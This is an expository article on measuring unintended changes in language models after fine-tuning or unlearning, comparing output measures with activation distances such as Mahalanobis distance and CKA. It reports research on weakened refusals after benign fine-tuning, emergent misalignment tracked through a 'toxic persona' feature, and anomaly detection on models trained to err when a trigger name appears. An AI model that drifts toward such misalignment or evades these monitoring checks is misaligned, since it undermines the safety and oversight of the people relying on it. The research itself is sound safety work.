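# Measuring unintended changes to a model through distances in representation space

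## Unintended changes and the two ways to measure them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). After a model's first training, developers usually train it further to teach it medicine or programming, to make it refuse dangerous requests, or to remove material it should not have learned. Every update adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. Because the same weights serve many tasks, an update can also alter abilities that developers did not mean to change.

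Researchers look for these side effects in the model's outputs, such as its answers, test scores and word probabilities, and in the activity inside the network. To measure internal changes, they record this activity on the same inputs before and after the update, then calculate the distance between the two recordings. The central question is whether these distances are a useful warning sign of harm, and whether they are a better one than measurements of the outputs.

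### How developers update a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those that receive a reward more likely.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and learns a small correction. Where a layer multiplies by a matrix $W$, LoRA uses $W + BA$, with $B$ tall and thin and $A$ short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $B$ has 8 columns (a "rank" of 8), LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models forget less under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, and *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) draws on this result. Still, the correction acts on every input that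 passes through the layer, so training few numbers does not guarantee a small effect.

Unlearning is an update meant to remove something from a model. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) describes the usual set-up, which has a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, separate data that helps to preserve and check everything else. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set so that the model gets worse at it. Another trains the model on random labels for those examples. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as retraining from scratch without the forget set, but retraining a large model usually takes too much compute.

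### Layers, activations and outputs

A network is a chain of layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write it as

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)},$$

where each layer $f^{(l)}$ takes in a vector and passes a new one to the next layer. The vector that a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation (other names are hidden state and representation). Run $N$ inputs through the model, stack the activations of one layer, and the result is a matrix with $N$ rows and one column per neuron. Comparing two models internally means comparing two such matrices, which requires a fixed set of comparison inputs for both.

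A language model has a separate activation for each token at each layer, so researchers have to choose which ones to keep. For example, in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) kept the activation at the last token of each of 750 prompts, at five layers spread through the network.

The model turns its last activation into an output distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. Each coordinate of this distribution has a fixed meaning, so if the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, it is clear what changed. Much of the difficulty in measuring internal change arises because the coordinates of a middle-layer activation have no such fixed meaning. Rotating the whole activation space can change every number while leaving all the information in place.

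### What counts as collateral change

Collateral change is any unintended difference between the base model (the model before the update) and the updated model. It may be harmful or harmless.

It is sometimes fairer to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data than with the base model. If half the cat pictures are deleted from a training set, a model retrained from scratch may do a little worse on the other cat pictures, and an unlearning method shouldn't be blamed for that loss. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) therefore counts damage to non-deleted examples as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it. This definition is stricter, but it requires the retrained model, which was practical because the paper used small image classifiers.

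The phrase "the update changed the model" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The plainest unintended change is lost capability, where the model gets worse at a task it used to do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then scored it on unrelated tests. Supervised fine-tuning improved the model on the new task but substantially lowered its scores on the unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning produced similar gains and left those scores almost unchanged.

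Lost safety behavior is a different failure, because the model can remain fully capable while complying with requests that the base model refused. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that training on ordinary medical, legal or coding data can weaken refusals even when the data contains no harmful examples. A developer who trains a model on medical data and checks only its medical scores will not notice the weaker refusals.

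A model can also change internally before any effect is visible. Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models on data about helpfulness and harmlessness and tracked the shape of the cloud that their activations form. In three of the models, which had no earlier instruction training, the cloud reorganized early in training while the refusal rate stayed at around 2 to 3 percent. This is limited evidence of a hidden change, because a refusal rate that low has little room to fall, and the models' output probabilities, a finer measure of behavior, did shift.

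Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and tracked a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in activation space that is active on speech by morally dubious characters. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data was bad, though the models still scored 0 percent on a test of malicious behavior. Scores rose above zero only at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature was therefore an early warning across training mixtures, but the result does not establish that the internal change would have led to malicious behavior in the models trained on 5 percent bad data, which never scored above zero.

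### Behavioral measures

The standard check for lost capability is accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the update. Shenfeld and colleagues used six, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and counted any drop as forgetting. But the change in average accuracy can understate forgetting, because gains offset losses. If an update makes a model get 80 questions wrong that it used to get right on a 1,000-question test, and 80 right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counts the two separately, with right-to-wrong answers as forgetting and wrong-to-right answers as gains.

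The usual measure of safety is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Seth and colleagues average it over seven benchmarks and measure the severity of the damage by how far this average falls below the original model's. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so they separately report how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, and they also track capability. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer. These requests are often disguised to get past the model's training. The two rates need not add up to one, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce something useless.

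Perplexity needs only ordinary text, with no questions and no answer key. It is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A rise on general text suggests damage, but it can also mean that the model now prefers a different style.

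Membership inference is used mainly to evaluate unlearning. It tries to determine whether a passage was in the training data, typically from the probability the model assigns to it. If the test still identifies the forget set as training data, that set still influences the model. But these tests can mislead, and Dorna and colleagues found that compressing a model's weights could alone change the results.

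Output KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions, is the behavioral measure that most resembles an internal distance. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi$ for the updated one. For an input $x$ and possible outputs $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

averaged over a chosen set of inputs. It is zero when the distributions agree and has no upper limit.

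KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The direction above, forward KL, weights each output by its probability under the base model, so it is large when the update has taken probability away from outputs that were likely under the base model. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, weights each output by its probability under the updated model, so it is large when outputs that are likely under that model were unlikely under the base model. If the base model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the updated model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is about 1.61 (using natural logarithms) and reverse KL is about 0.64. Forward KL is larger because it gives the second answer, which the update nearly eliminated, a weight of 0.5 rather than 0.01.

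Unlike an activation distance, output KL has a proven link to test scores. *TMS* (2026) uses standard inequalities to show that if every answer gets a score between 0 and 1, the expected score changes by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. This bound is loose, since a KL of 0.02 on every input already permits a change of 20 percentage points, and a KL of 0.5 or more permits any change at all. A large KL may also do no harm to the score. Finally, the bound uses the KL on the test's own inputs, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task's inputs and use it to predict losses elsewhere. No such inequality covers that prediction, so it has to be supported by experiment.

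### What each family could offer

A benchmark can detect only the changes its questions test for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) rewrote ten facts in an 8-billion-parameter model by editing its weights directly. A standard set of yes-or-no personality questions showed almost no change. They then had one language model read longer answers from the original and edited models and propose differences, and a second one test each proposal on fresh answers. On prompts from the same personality dataset, an average of 41 of 135 proposals passed the test. For example, the edited model kept digressing to Albania, Belarus and the USSR, apparently because the edits had involved facts such as Albania's capital.

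The choice of prompts mattered just as much. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the same method confirmed no differences on the personality prompts. It confirmed about 10 of 50 on prompts that ask the model to continue a text about a real person or thing, where the model's answers had become vaguer and less accurate. Behavior did reveal the side effects when the prompts had the right content and form, but it is hard to know which prompts to use.

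Internal measures need comparison inputs, but they don't need correct answers, a judge or a prior guess about what broke. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) predicts side effects from changes in internal features without even using the fine-tuning data. However, testers need the model itself to measure its activations, and outsiders don't have that access for most commercial systems. Most output comparisons only require the ability to query the model.

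The deeper problem is that an activation distance does not translate directly into harm. A hospital can decide whether to accept a five-point loss on a medical exam, but to judge a distance of 12 at layer 20, it would first need to know how much harm usually accompanies such a distance. Klabunde and colleagues warn that one generally cannot expect internal and output measures to correlate. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports experiments in which models with very similar representations performed alike, but models with quite different representations often did too. On that evidence, a small distance indicates similar performance more reliably than a large distance indicates different performance.

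### What "better predictor" means

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, turned the argument over which internal measure to trust into something testable. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and ignore those that do not (specificity). Their procedure carries over to collateral change with small adjustments:

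1. Collect many updated versions of one base model, with different data, training methods and settings.
2. Compute the candidate measure between the base model and each version, on fixed comparison inputs.
3. Only then test each version for the harm in question, such as lost accuracy or lost refusals.
4. Check how well the order of the versions by the measure matches their order by harm.

The last step uses a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Ranks suit internal measures because they need no unit. However, the harm should keep its sign. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, correlates those measures with the absolute difference in accuracy between models, which is sensible for its purpose but treats improvements and losses alike.

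One measure is then a better predictor than another if it tracks the same harm more closely across the same models. If the models differ mostly in how long they trained, nearly every measure will rise along with the damage, so a high correlation is weak evidence for any particular measure. The comparison also needs enough models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that output KL rose with forgetting on one dataset and often fell as forgetting increased on another, but it tested only six models in each setting. With six models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

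### Detecting, locating and forecasting

People use these measures for detection as well as prediction. Detection means checking whether anything beyond the intended change has happened. Since almost any training moves the activations a little, a detector needs a threshold, and Ding and colleagues based theirs on the distance between models that differ only in their random starting point. Detectors are judged by their false alarms and misses.

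Locating a change means finding which inputs, layers or features it affects. Dolgova and Stich made a classifier of handwritten digits unlearn the digit 9. Of the remaining digits, those whose activations were closest to those of the 9s lost the most accuracy. Closeness inside the model therefore indicated where the damage was, while an average over all the digits would have hidden the differences between them.

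Forecasting, the hardest of these, means predicting how much harm a test will show before anyone runs it. A measure can detect a change without forecasting harm. Shenfeld and colleagues detected activation drift during training, but the same amount of drift came with different amounts of forgetting depending on the training method. Understanding individual training steps is not enough either. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* reports that an accurate model of how a network responds to small updates still failed to predict which facts the network would forget over a whole run.

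## Measures of how far activations move

The most direct way to measure how an update changes a model's activations is to subtract the base model's activations from the updated model's. For each input $x$ in the comparison set $x_1,\dots,x_N$, let $h_0(x)$ be the base model's activation at a chosen layer and token position, and let $h_1(x)$ be the updated model's activation at the same point. The activation shift is $\delta(x) = h_1(x) - h_0(x)$.

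A displacement measure turns the $N$ shifts into a single number. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense because the updated model started from the base model's weights, so a given neuron usually plays the same role in both. If the two models had been trained separately, neuron 812 in one would not correspond to neuron 812 in the other.

The measured distance depends on the choice of inputs and token position. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran their models on the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text, because a shift on the forget set alone suggests a targeted change and a shift on all three suggests general damage. Researchers often measure at the last token of a prompt because the model predicts the next word from there. Averaging over all tokens covers more text but dilutes a change that affects only a few words.

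### Plain distances

The mean L1 shift adds up the absolute changes across neurons, and the mean L2 shift takes the ordinary straight-line length. Both then average over inputs:

$$\text{L1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j |\delta_j(x_i)|, \qquad \text{L2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j(x_i)^2}.$$

L1 distance gives more weight to many small changes than L2 distance does. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, a change of 0.1 in every neuron has an L2 length of 6.4 and an L1 length of about 410, while a change of 6.4 in a single neuron has a length of 6.4 by both measures. Applying the same rotation to both models' activations leaves the L2 distance unchanged but can change the L1 distance, which depends on how the change is spread across neurons.

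Neither number means much without a scale. A shift of 6 is large if the base model's activations have a length of 10 and tiny if they have a length of 1,000, so it helps to divide by the length of $h_0(x)$. Cosine similarity avoids the problem by comparing directions only:

$$\cos(h_0,h_1) = \frac{h_0 \cdot h_1}{\|h_0\|\,\|h_1\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It does not detect changes in length. If an update doubled every activation, the cosine similarity would still be 1, but the L2 distance between the old and new activations would equal the length of the original activation.

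The centroid shift is the distance between the mean activation before the update and the mean activation after it. It equals the length of the average shift, $\|\bar\delta\|$, so movements in opposite directions cancel. If the activations for half the inputs move 3 units one way and the rest move 3 units the opposite way, the mean L2 shift is 3 and the centroid shift is 0. The centroid shift cannot exceed the mean L2 shift, and the two are equal only when all the activations move in the same direction. Reporting both helps distinguish an update that moves all the activations in one direction from one that moves them in different directions.

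Mean PCA distance, which Xu and colleagues introduced to study whether unlearned knowledge can return, is a narrower version of the centroid shift. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Let $c_{l,1}$ and $c_{l,2}$ be the top two such directions for the base model at layer $l$, and $\bar\delta_l$ the average shift there. Then

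$$\text{mean PCA distance} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{(c_{l,1}\cdot\bar\delta_l)^2 + (c_{l,2}\cdot\bar\delta_l)^2}.$$

This measure is the part of the centroid shift that lies in the base model's main plane, averaged over the $L$ layers. As with the full centroid shift, movements in opposite directions can cancel out. The measure also misses any movement outside the plane, which leaves 4,094 directions unmeasured in a layer with 4,096 neurons. Researchers can also project shifts onto directions chosen for their meaning, such as those involved in refusing harmful requests.

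The values are also hard to compare between models. Xu and colleagues measured a mean PCA distance of 25.9 in one model and 1.8 in another after gradient ascent at the same learning rate, yet the first still scored 75 percent on the forget set and the second scored 0.1 percent. One likely reason is that activations are larger or more spread out in some models than in others.

### Mahalanobis distance

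Mahalanobis distance provides a scale by comparing movement in each direction with how much activations normally vary along it. For an activation $h$ and a reference set of activations with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix records how much each neuron varies and which neurons rise and fall together. Along the principal components, the squared Mahalanobis distance simplifies to $d_M^2 = \sum_k z_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $z_k$ is how far the activation lies from the mean along component $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the normal variance along that component. Each term is the square of how many standard deviations the activation lies from the mean.

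Mahalanobis distance can pick out unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are both at an L2 distance of 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because the two neurons usually rise and fall together, which makes opposite values like these rare.

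For collateral change there are two ways to use the formula, and they answer different questions. One measures the length of the shift in units of normal variation, with $\Sigma_0$ estimated from the base model:

$$\sqrt{\delta(x)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}\, \delta(x)}.$$

The other takes the updated model's activation and measures how far it lies from the base model's whole distribution:

$$\sqrt{(h_1(x)-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h_1(x)-\mu_0)}.$$

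An activation's distance from the distribution measures how unusual the activation is. It indicates change only when compared with the same input's distance before the update. For example, along a direction with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an update that moves an input from $-2$ to $+2$ produces a shift of length 4, but the new activation is no more unusual than the old one. An update that moves an input from 2 to 0 produces a shift of length 2 and makes the activation more typical. An input that stays at 3 has a shift of 0 but a distance from the distribution of 3.

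Raw values also need a point of comparison, because the distance grows with the number of dimensions. The average squared distance of a reference activation from the reference mean equals the number of dimensions $d$, so with 4,096 dimensions a distance of about 64 is normal. The average squared distance between the activations for two unrelated inputs is $2d$, which gives a distance of about 90. An update that shifts activations by that much moves them about as far as swapping each input for a random one would.

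### Estimating the covariance

The formula requires the inverse of $\Sigma$, which researchers must estimate from a limited number of inputs. A covariance matrix for 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With $n$ inputs, the estimate can show variation in at most $n-1$ directions. The 750 prompts that Malhotra and colleagues used would leave at least 3,347 directions with an estimated variance of zero. The estimate then has no inverse, and any movement in those directions would count as infinitely large.

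Having slightly more inputs than dimensions isn't enough either. Suppose every direction has a true variance of 1 and a researcher collects 5,000 independent inputs. Random matrix theory predicts that the smallest estimated variance will be around 0.01, so a shift along that direction would look about ten times too long. These errors affect Mahalanobis distance more than most statistics, because it gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variance.

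One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that treats all directions alike:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\bar\lambda I,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance, $I$ the identity matrix and $\rho$ a number between 0 and 1. With $\bar\lambda = 5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, a direction with an estimated variance of 0 gets a variance of 0.5, and a direction with a variance of 100 gets 90.5. Another remedy is to run PCA first, keep only the leading components, and compute the distance there.

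The two remedies can give very different distances. In the example above, a shift of 3 along the direction with zero estimated variance has a length of 4.2 after shrinkage but 0 after PCA, because PCA discards that direction. A reported Mahalanobis distance is therefore incomplete without the shrinkage setting or the number of components.

### Its record as an anomaly detector

The most direct tests of Mahalanobis distance on language model activations come from work on mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers in this area try to flag inputs that a model processes unusually, without knowing in advance what might go wrong.

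In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in a Bob prompt only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers fitted a mean and covariance to the easiest quarter of the Alice prompts, then checked whether Mahalanobis distance could separate the hardest Bob prompts from the hardest Alice prompts.

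At each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the activation whether a statement is true. They then applied the distance to a vector of the probes' outputs instead of to raw activations. This vector has only one number per layer, which makes the covariance easy to estimate. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a random Bob prompt gets a larger distance than a random Alice prompt, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over datasets, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the type of probe.

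Those scores could reflect only the difference in names, since every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested on names that the detector had not seen. On Mistral 7B, detection was no better on any dataset except modular addition, and was often much worse. With the new names, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

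Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the distance scored 0.925 on addition and 0.936 on multiplication, but only 0.513 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. The hemisphere score is weak evidence against the distance, because Llama had not learned to answer those questions differently for the Bob-like names and there was little to detect. Sentiment questions are a fairer test because Llama had learned the different behavior there, but the average over all the detectors was only 0.53.

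Conversely, the distance separated the two kinds of prompt well on modular addition, even though Mistral's answers there hardly depended on the name. The detector also worked about as well on questions where the correct answer and Bob's answer coincide (0.828 on Mistral) as on those where they differ (0.790). It was therefore detecting an unusual context or way of processing, whether or not the answer was wrong, so it is a poor guide to harm by itself.

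It is also unclear how much of the success is due to Mahalanobis distance in particular. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbors do. It scored slightly higher on both models, and its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance across datasets and layers. The content of the activations seems to have mattered more than the choice between these two measures.

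These experiments compare different inputs to the same model, but measuring unintended changes requires comparing different models on the same input. The experiments offer some support for using Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual activations. They do not test whether a larger Mahalanobis shift goes with a greater loss of capability or safety across many fine-tuned or unlearned versions of one model. Xu and colleagues did follow models through unlearning, but they did not measure Mahalanobis distance.

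### In-Distribution Steering

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without training. At each step of text generation, it adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$, which becomes $h + \alpha v$. Steering has no effect if $\alpha$ is too small and can reduce the output to gibberish if $\alpha$ is too large. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to set the strength separately for each token and layer.

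They first collect prompts on which the model shows the desired behavior and prompts on which it does not. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. They then apply PCA, keep enough components to explain 40 percent of the variance, and measure how far the activations in the desired group lie from that group's mean. The 95th percentile of these distances becomes the limit $\epsilon$. During generation, the method uses the largest $\alpha$ that satisfies

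$$d_M\big(\mathrm{PCA}(h + \alpha v)\big)^2 \le \epsilon^2.$$

The left side is a quadratic function of $\alpha$, so the quadratic formula gives the answer directly. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the method picks the one that brings it closest. Otherwise it takes the largest permitted strength, which pushes the activation to the far edge of the normal range. In one dimension with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a limit of 2, an activation at $-5$ would end up at $+2$.

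Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering with three alternatives on six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. It had the highest average steering score on every model in open-ended writing tasks. Among the alternatives, MERA, which pushes each activation to a preset level along the steering direction, failed most clearly. On a task about refusing harmful requests, MERA's text from Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 27.5, against 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. However, the researchers had calibrated MERA's level on a spam-filtering dataset, which may not suit this task. Steering with a fixed strength of 1 and no distance limit also produced coherent text, with a perplexity of 5.0, and its steering score was only somewhat lower (0.75 against 0.86).

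Pushing activations too far breaks the text, and a Mahalanobis limit is a workable way to prevent that, but the comparison does not establish that it works better than a limit on plain L2 length. The researchers also varied how much variance they retained on Gemma-2-2B and found that steering worked best with 30 to 42 percent. They attribute the decline above that range to unreliable distances in high dimensions, the same problem that makes the covariance hard to estimate.

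### Weighting by the second moment

Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to movement along high-variance directions, because activations routinely vary along them. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead give such movement more weight, arguing that the model relies heavily on these directions.

Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents features, such as a topic or a tone, as directions in activation space. If $f$ is the direction of some feature, then $f \cdot h$ measures how strongly the activation $h$ expresses it. A shift $\delta$ changes that by $f \cdot \delta$. Squaring the change and averaging over all the features other than the one being steered gives what they call collateral damage:

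$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f\cdot\delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]\, \delta.$$

The quantity measures a change in activations, not a loss in performance as its name might suggest. Since nobody has a complete list of a model's features, Nguyen and colleagues replace $\mathbb{E}[ff^\top]$ with $S = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations. They estimate $S$ from 100,000 tokens of web text, after scaling every activation to length 1. $S$ resembles the covariance matrix, but without the mean subtracted, so movement along the average activation also gets a large weight. Because the measure multiplies by $S$ rather than its inverse, zero variances cause no problem.

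A two-dimensional example makes the conflict plain. Suppose activations have a mean of 0, a variance of 100 along one axis and a variance of 1 along the other. With a mean of 0, the covariance and second-moment matrices are the same. A shift of 3 along either axis has these lengths:

| Measure | Axis with variance 100 | Axis with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\delta}$ | 3 | 3 |
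| Mahalanobis, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$ | 0.3 | 3 |
| Second-moment, $\sqrt{\delta^\top S\,\delta}$ | 30 | 3 |

By Mahalanobis distance, the shift along the narrow axis is ten times larger than the other. By the second-moment measure, it is ten times smaller. (Nguyen and colleagues leave out the square root, so their own values would be 900 and 9.)

A shift along either the wide or the narrow axis could do harm. Suppose the wide axis separates chemistry texts from biology texts, and an update moves a chemistry question to the biology side. The new activation is still typical of the base distribution, so its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution is small, but the model may now process the question incorrectly. A shift along the narrow axis can produce values that later layers have almost never received and may handle poorly. Variance alone does not determine which shift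 does more harm, because that depends on how the later layers use each direction.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their measure with lost performance by steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at many strengths, with two methods, and scoring it on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. The correlation between the measure and accuracy was below $-0.9$ on every benchmark. But stronger steering increases the shift by almost any measure, so plain L2 distance might have correlated with accuracy just as strongly.

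A more telling comparison is between their steering method, COAST, and an older one, Slerp. Both rotate the activation until it reaches a chosen alignment with the steering direction. Slerp takes the shortest route, which minimizes plain distance, while COAST searches for the endpoint with the least second-moment-weighted change. If weighted distance measured harm much better than plain distance, COAST should preserve clearly more accuracy. Across four models, the average accuracies differed by at most about a third of a percentage point, and each method was more accurate on two. COAST steered slightly more successfully on three of the four. However, the test may have been too weak to separate the methods, because COAST started from Slerp's solution and took only one optimization step.

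## Measures of preserved structure and readable information

A displacement measure can be large even when an update loses no information. For example, rotating the whole activation space moves nearly every point but preserves the distances between them. Structural measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) and nearest-neighbor overlap, therefore compare the relations among inputs. Probes test more narrowly whether a simple classifier can still extract a particular piece of information from the activations.

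### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to compare separately trained networks, whose neurons do not correspond. CKA measures how similar the inputs' representations are to each other within each model, then compares those similarities between the two models.

Take one layer's activations for the $N$ comparison inputs and subtract the average activation from each. This gives a matrix $H_0$ for the base model and $H_1$ for the updated model, with one row per input. The product $H_0H_0^\top$ is a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, and its entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their two activations. The entry is positive if the two activations lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. Linear CKA treats the two models' tables as two long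 lists of numbers and takes the cosine similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle H_0H_0^\top,\, H_1H_1^\top\rangle}{\|H_0H_0^\top\|_F\,\|H_1H_1^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|H_1^\top H_0\|_F^2}{\|H_0^\top H_0\|_F\,\|H_1^\top H_1\|_F}.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two forms are equal, but the second is faster to compute when there are more inputs than neurons. The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

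CKA stays at exactly 1 if an update adds the same vector to every activation, rotates the activations, or scales them all by the same factor. Subtracting the average removes the added vector, however large it is. Rotation preserves every dot product, and scaling multiplies the whole table of dot products by one number, which cancels in the cosine.

CKA changes when some directions are stretched more than others, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure that stays the same under all invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 750 prompts and 4,096 neurons, such a measure would give practically every updated model the same score.

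They also tested the measures by training ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points, then trying to match each layer to its counterpart in another copy by picking the most similar one. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, while older measures based on canonical correlation analysis never exceeded 15.1 percent. But in Transformers, the type of network behind language models, the older measures also passed the test, and one did slightly better than linear CKA.

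A model's neurons usually still correspond to the same neurons after an update, so a comparison doesn't have to ignore rotation, and ignoring it can hide a change that matters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore pairs CKA with cosine similarity, because a pure rotation can lower cosine similarity while leaving CKA near 1. Low cosine similarity with high CKA suggests that the activations rotated together, while low CKA means that the relations among inputs changed.

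CKA also gives most of its weight to high-variance directions. In terms of principal components, its numerator is proportional to

$$\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\lambda'_j\,(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the base model's component $i$, $u_i$ is a unit-length list of the inputs' positions along that component, and the primes mark the updated model. If an update changes nothing, a component with a variance of 100 contributes 10,000 times as much to this sum as one with a variance of 1. Mahalanobis distance has the opposite bias.

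Intermediate values of CKA are hard to interpret. In *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis*, Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning to adapt an image model to five medical datasets. Its CKA with the original model averaged 0.52, but this does not mean that half the representation survived, because models trained from scratch on the medical data averaged 0.45. On two of the five datasets, the models trained from scratch were more similar to the original model than the fine-tuned one was. The usual estimate of CKA also suffers from sampling bias, and *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses a debiased version because adding noise could raise the ordinary score.

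### Nearest-neighbor overlap

A simpler way to compare structure is to check whether each input keeps the same neighbors. Let $S_0(x_i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest to that of $x_i$ in the base model, and $S_1(x_i)$ the $k$ closest in the updated model. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_0(x_i)\cap S_1(x_i)|}{k}.$$

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this measure of shared neighbors to compare 78 vision models, with 10 neighbors and 1,000 images. Two unrelated representations would share about 1 percent of their neighbors by chance with these settings. They preferred this measure to CKA, which had shown only a weak trend in their early comparisons. They also argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

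Overlap can detect a local change that barely affects CKA. Suppose eight inputs form two distant groups of four, at $-10$ and $+10$ on the first axis. On the second axis, the members of each group sit at 0, 1, 3 and 4. An update swaps the positions of the two middle members of each group. Every input now has a different nearest neighbor, so the overlap with $k=1$ falls from 1 to 0. CKA is still 0.9996, because the large gap between the groups dominates the table of dot products.

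Overlap is limited because it uses only the order of the distances. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, it ignores exact distances and the overall arrangement. Moving the two groups ten times further apart would leave the overlap at 1. The result also depends on $k$ and on whether the researcher measures closeness by straight-line distance or cosine.

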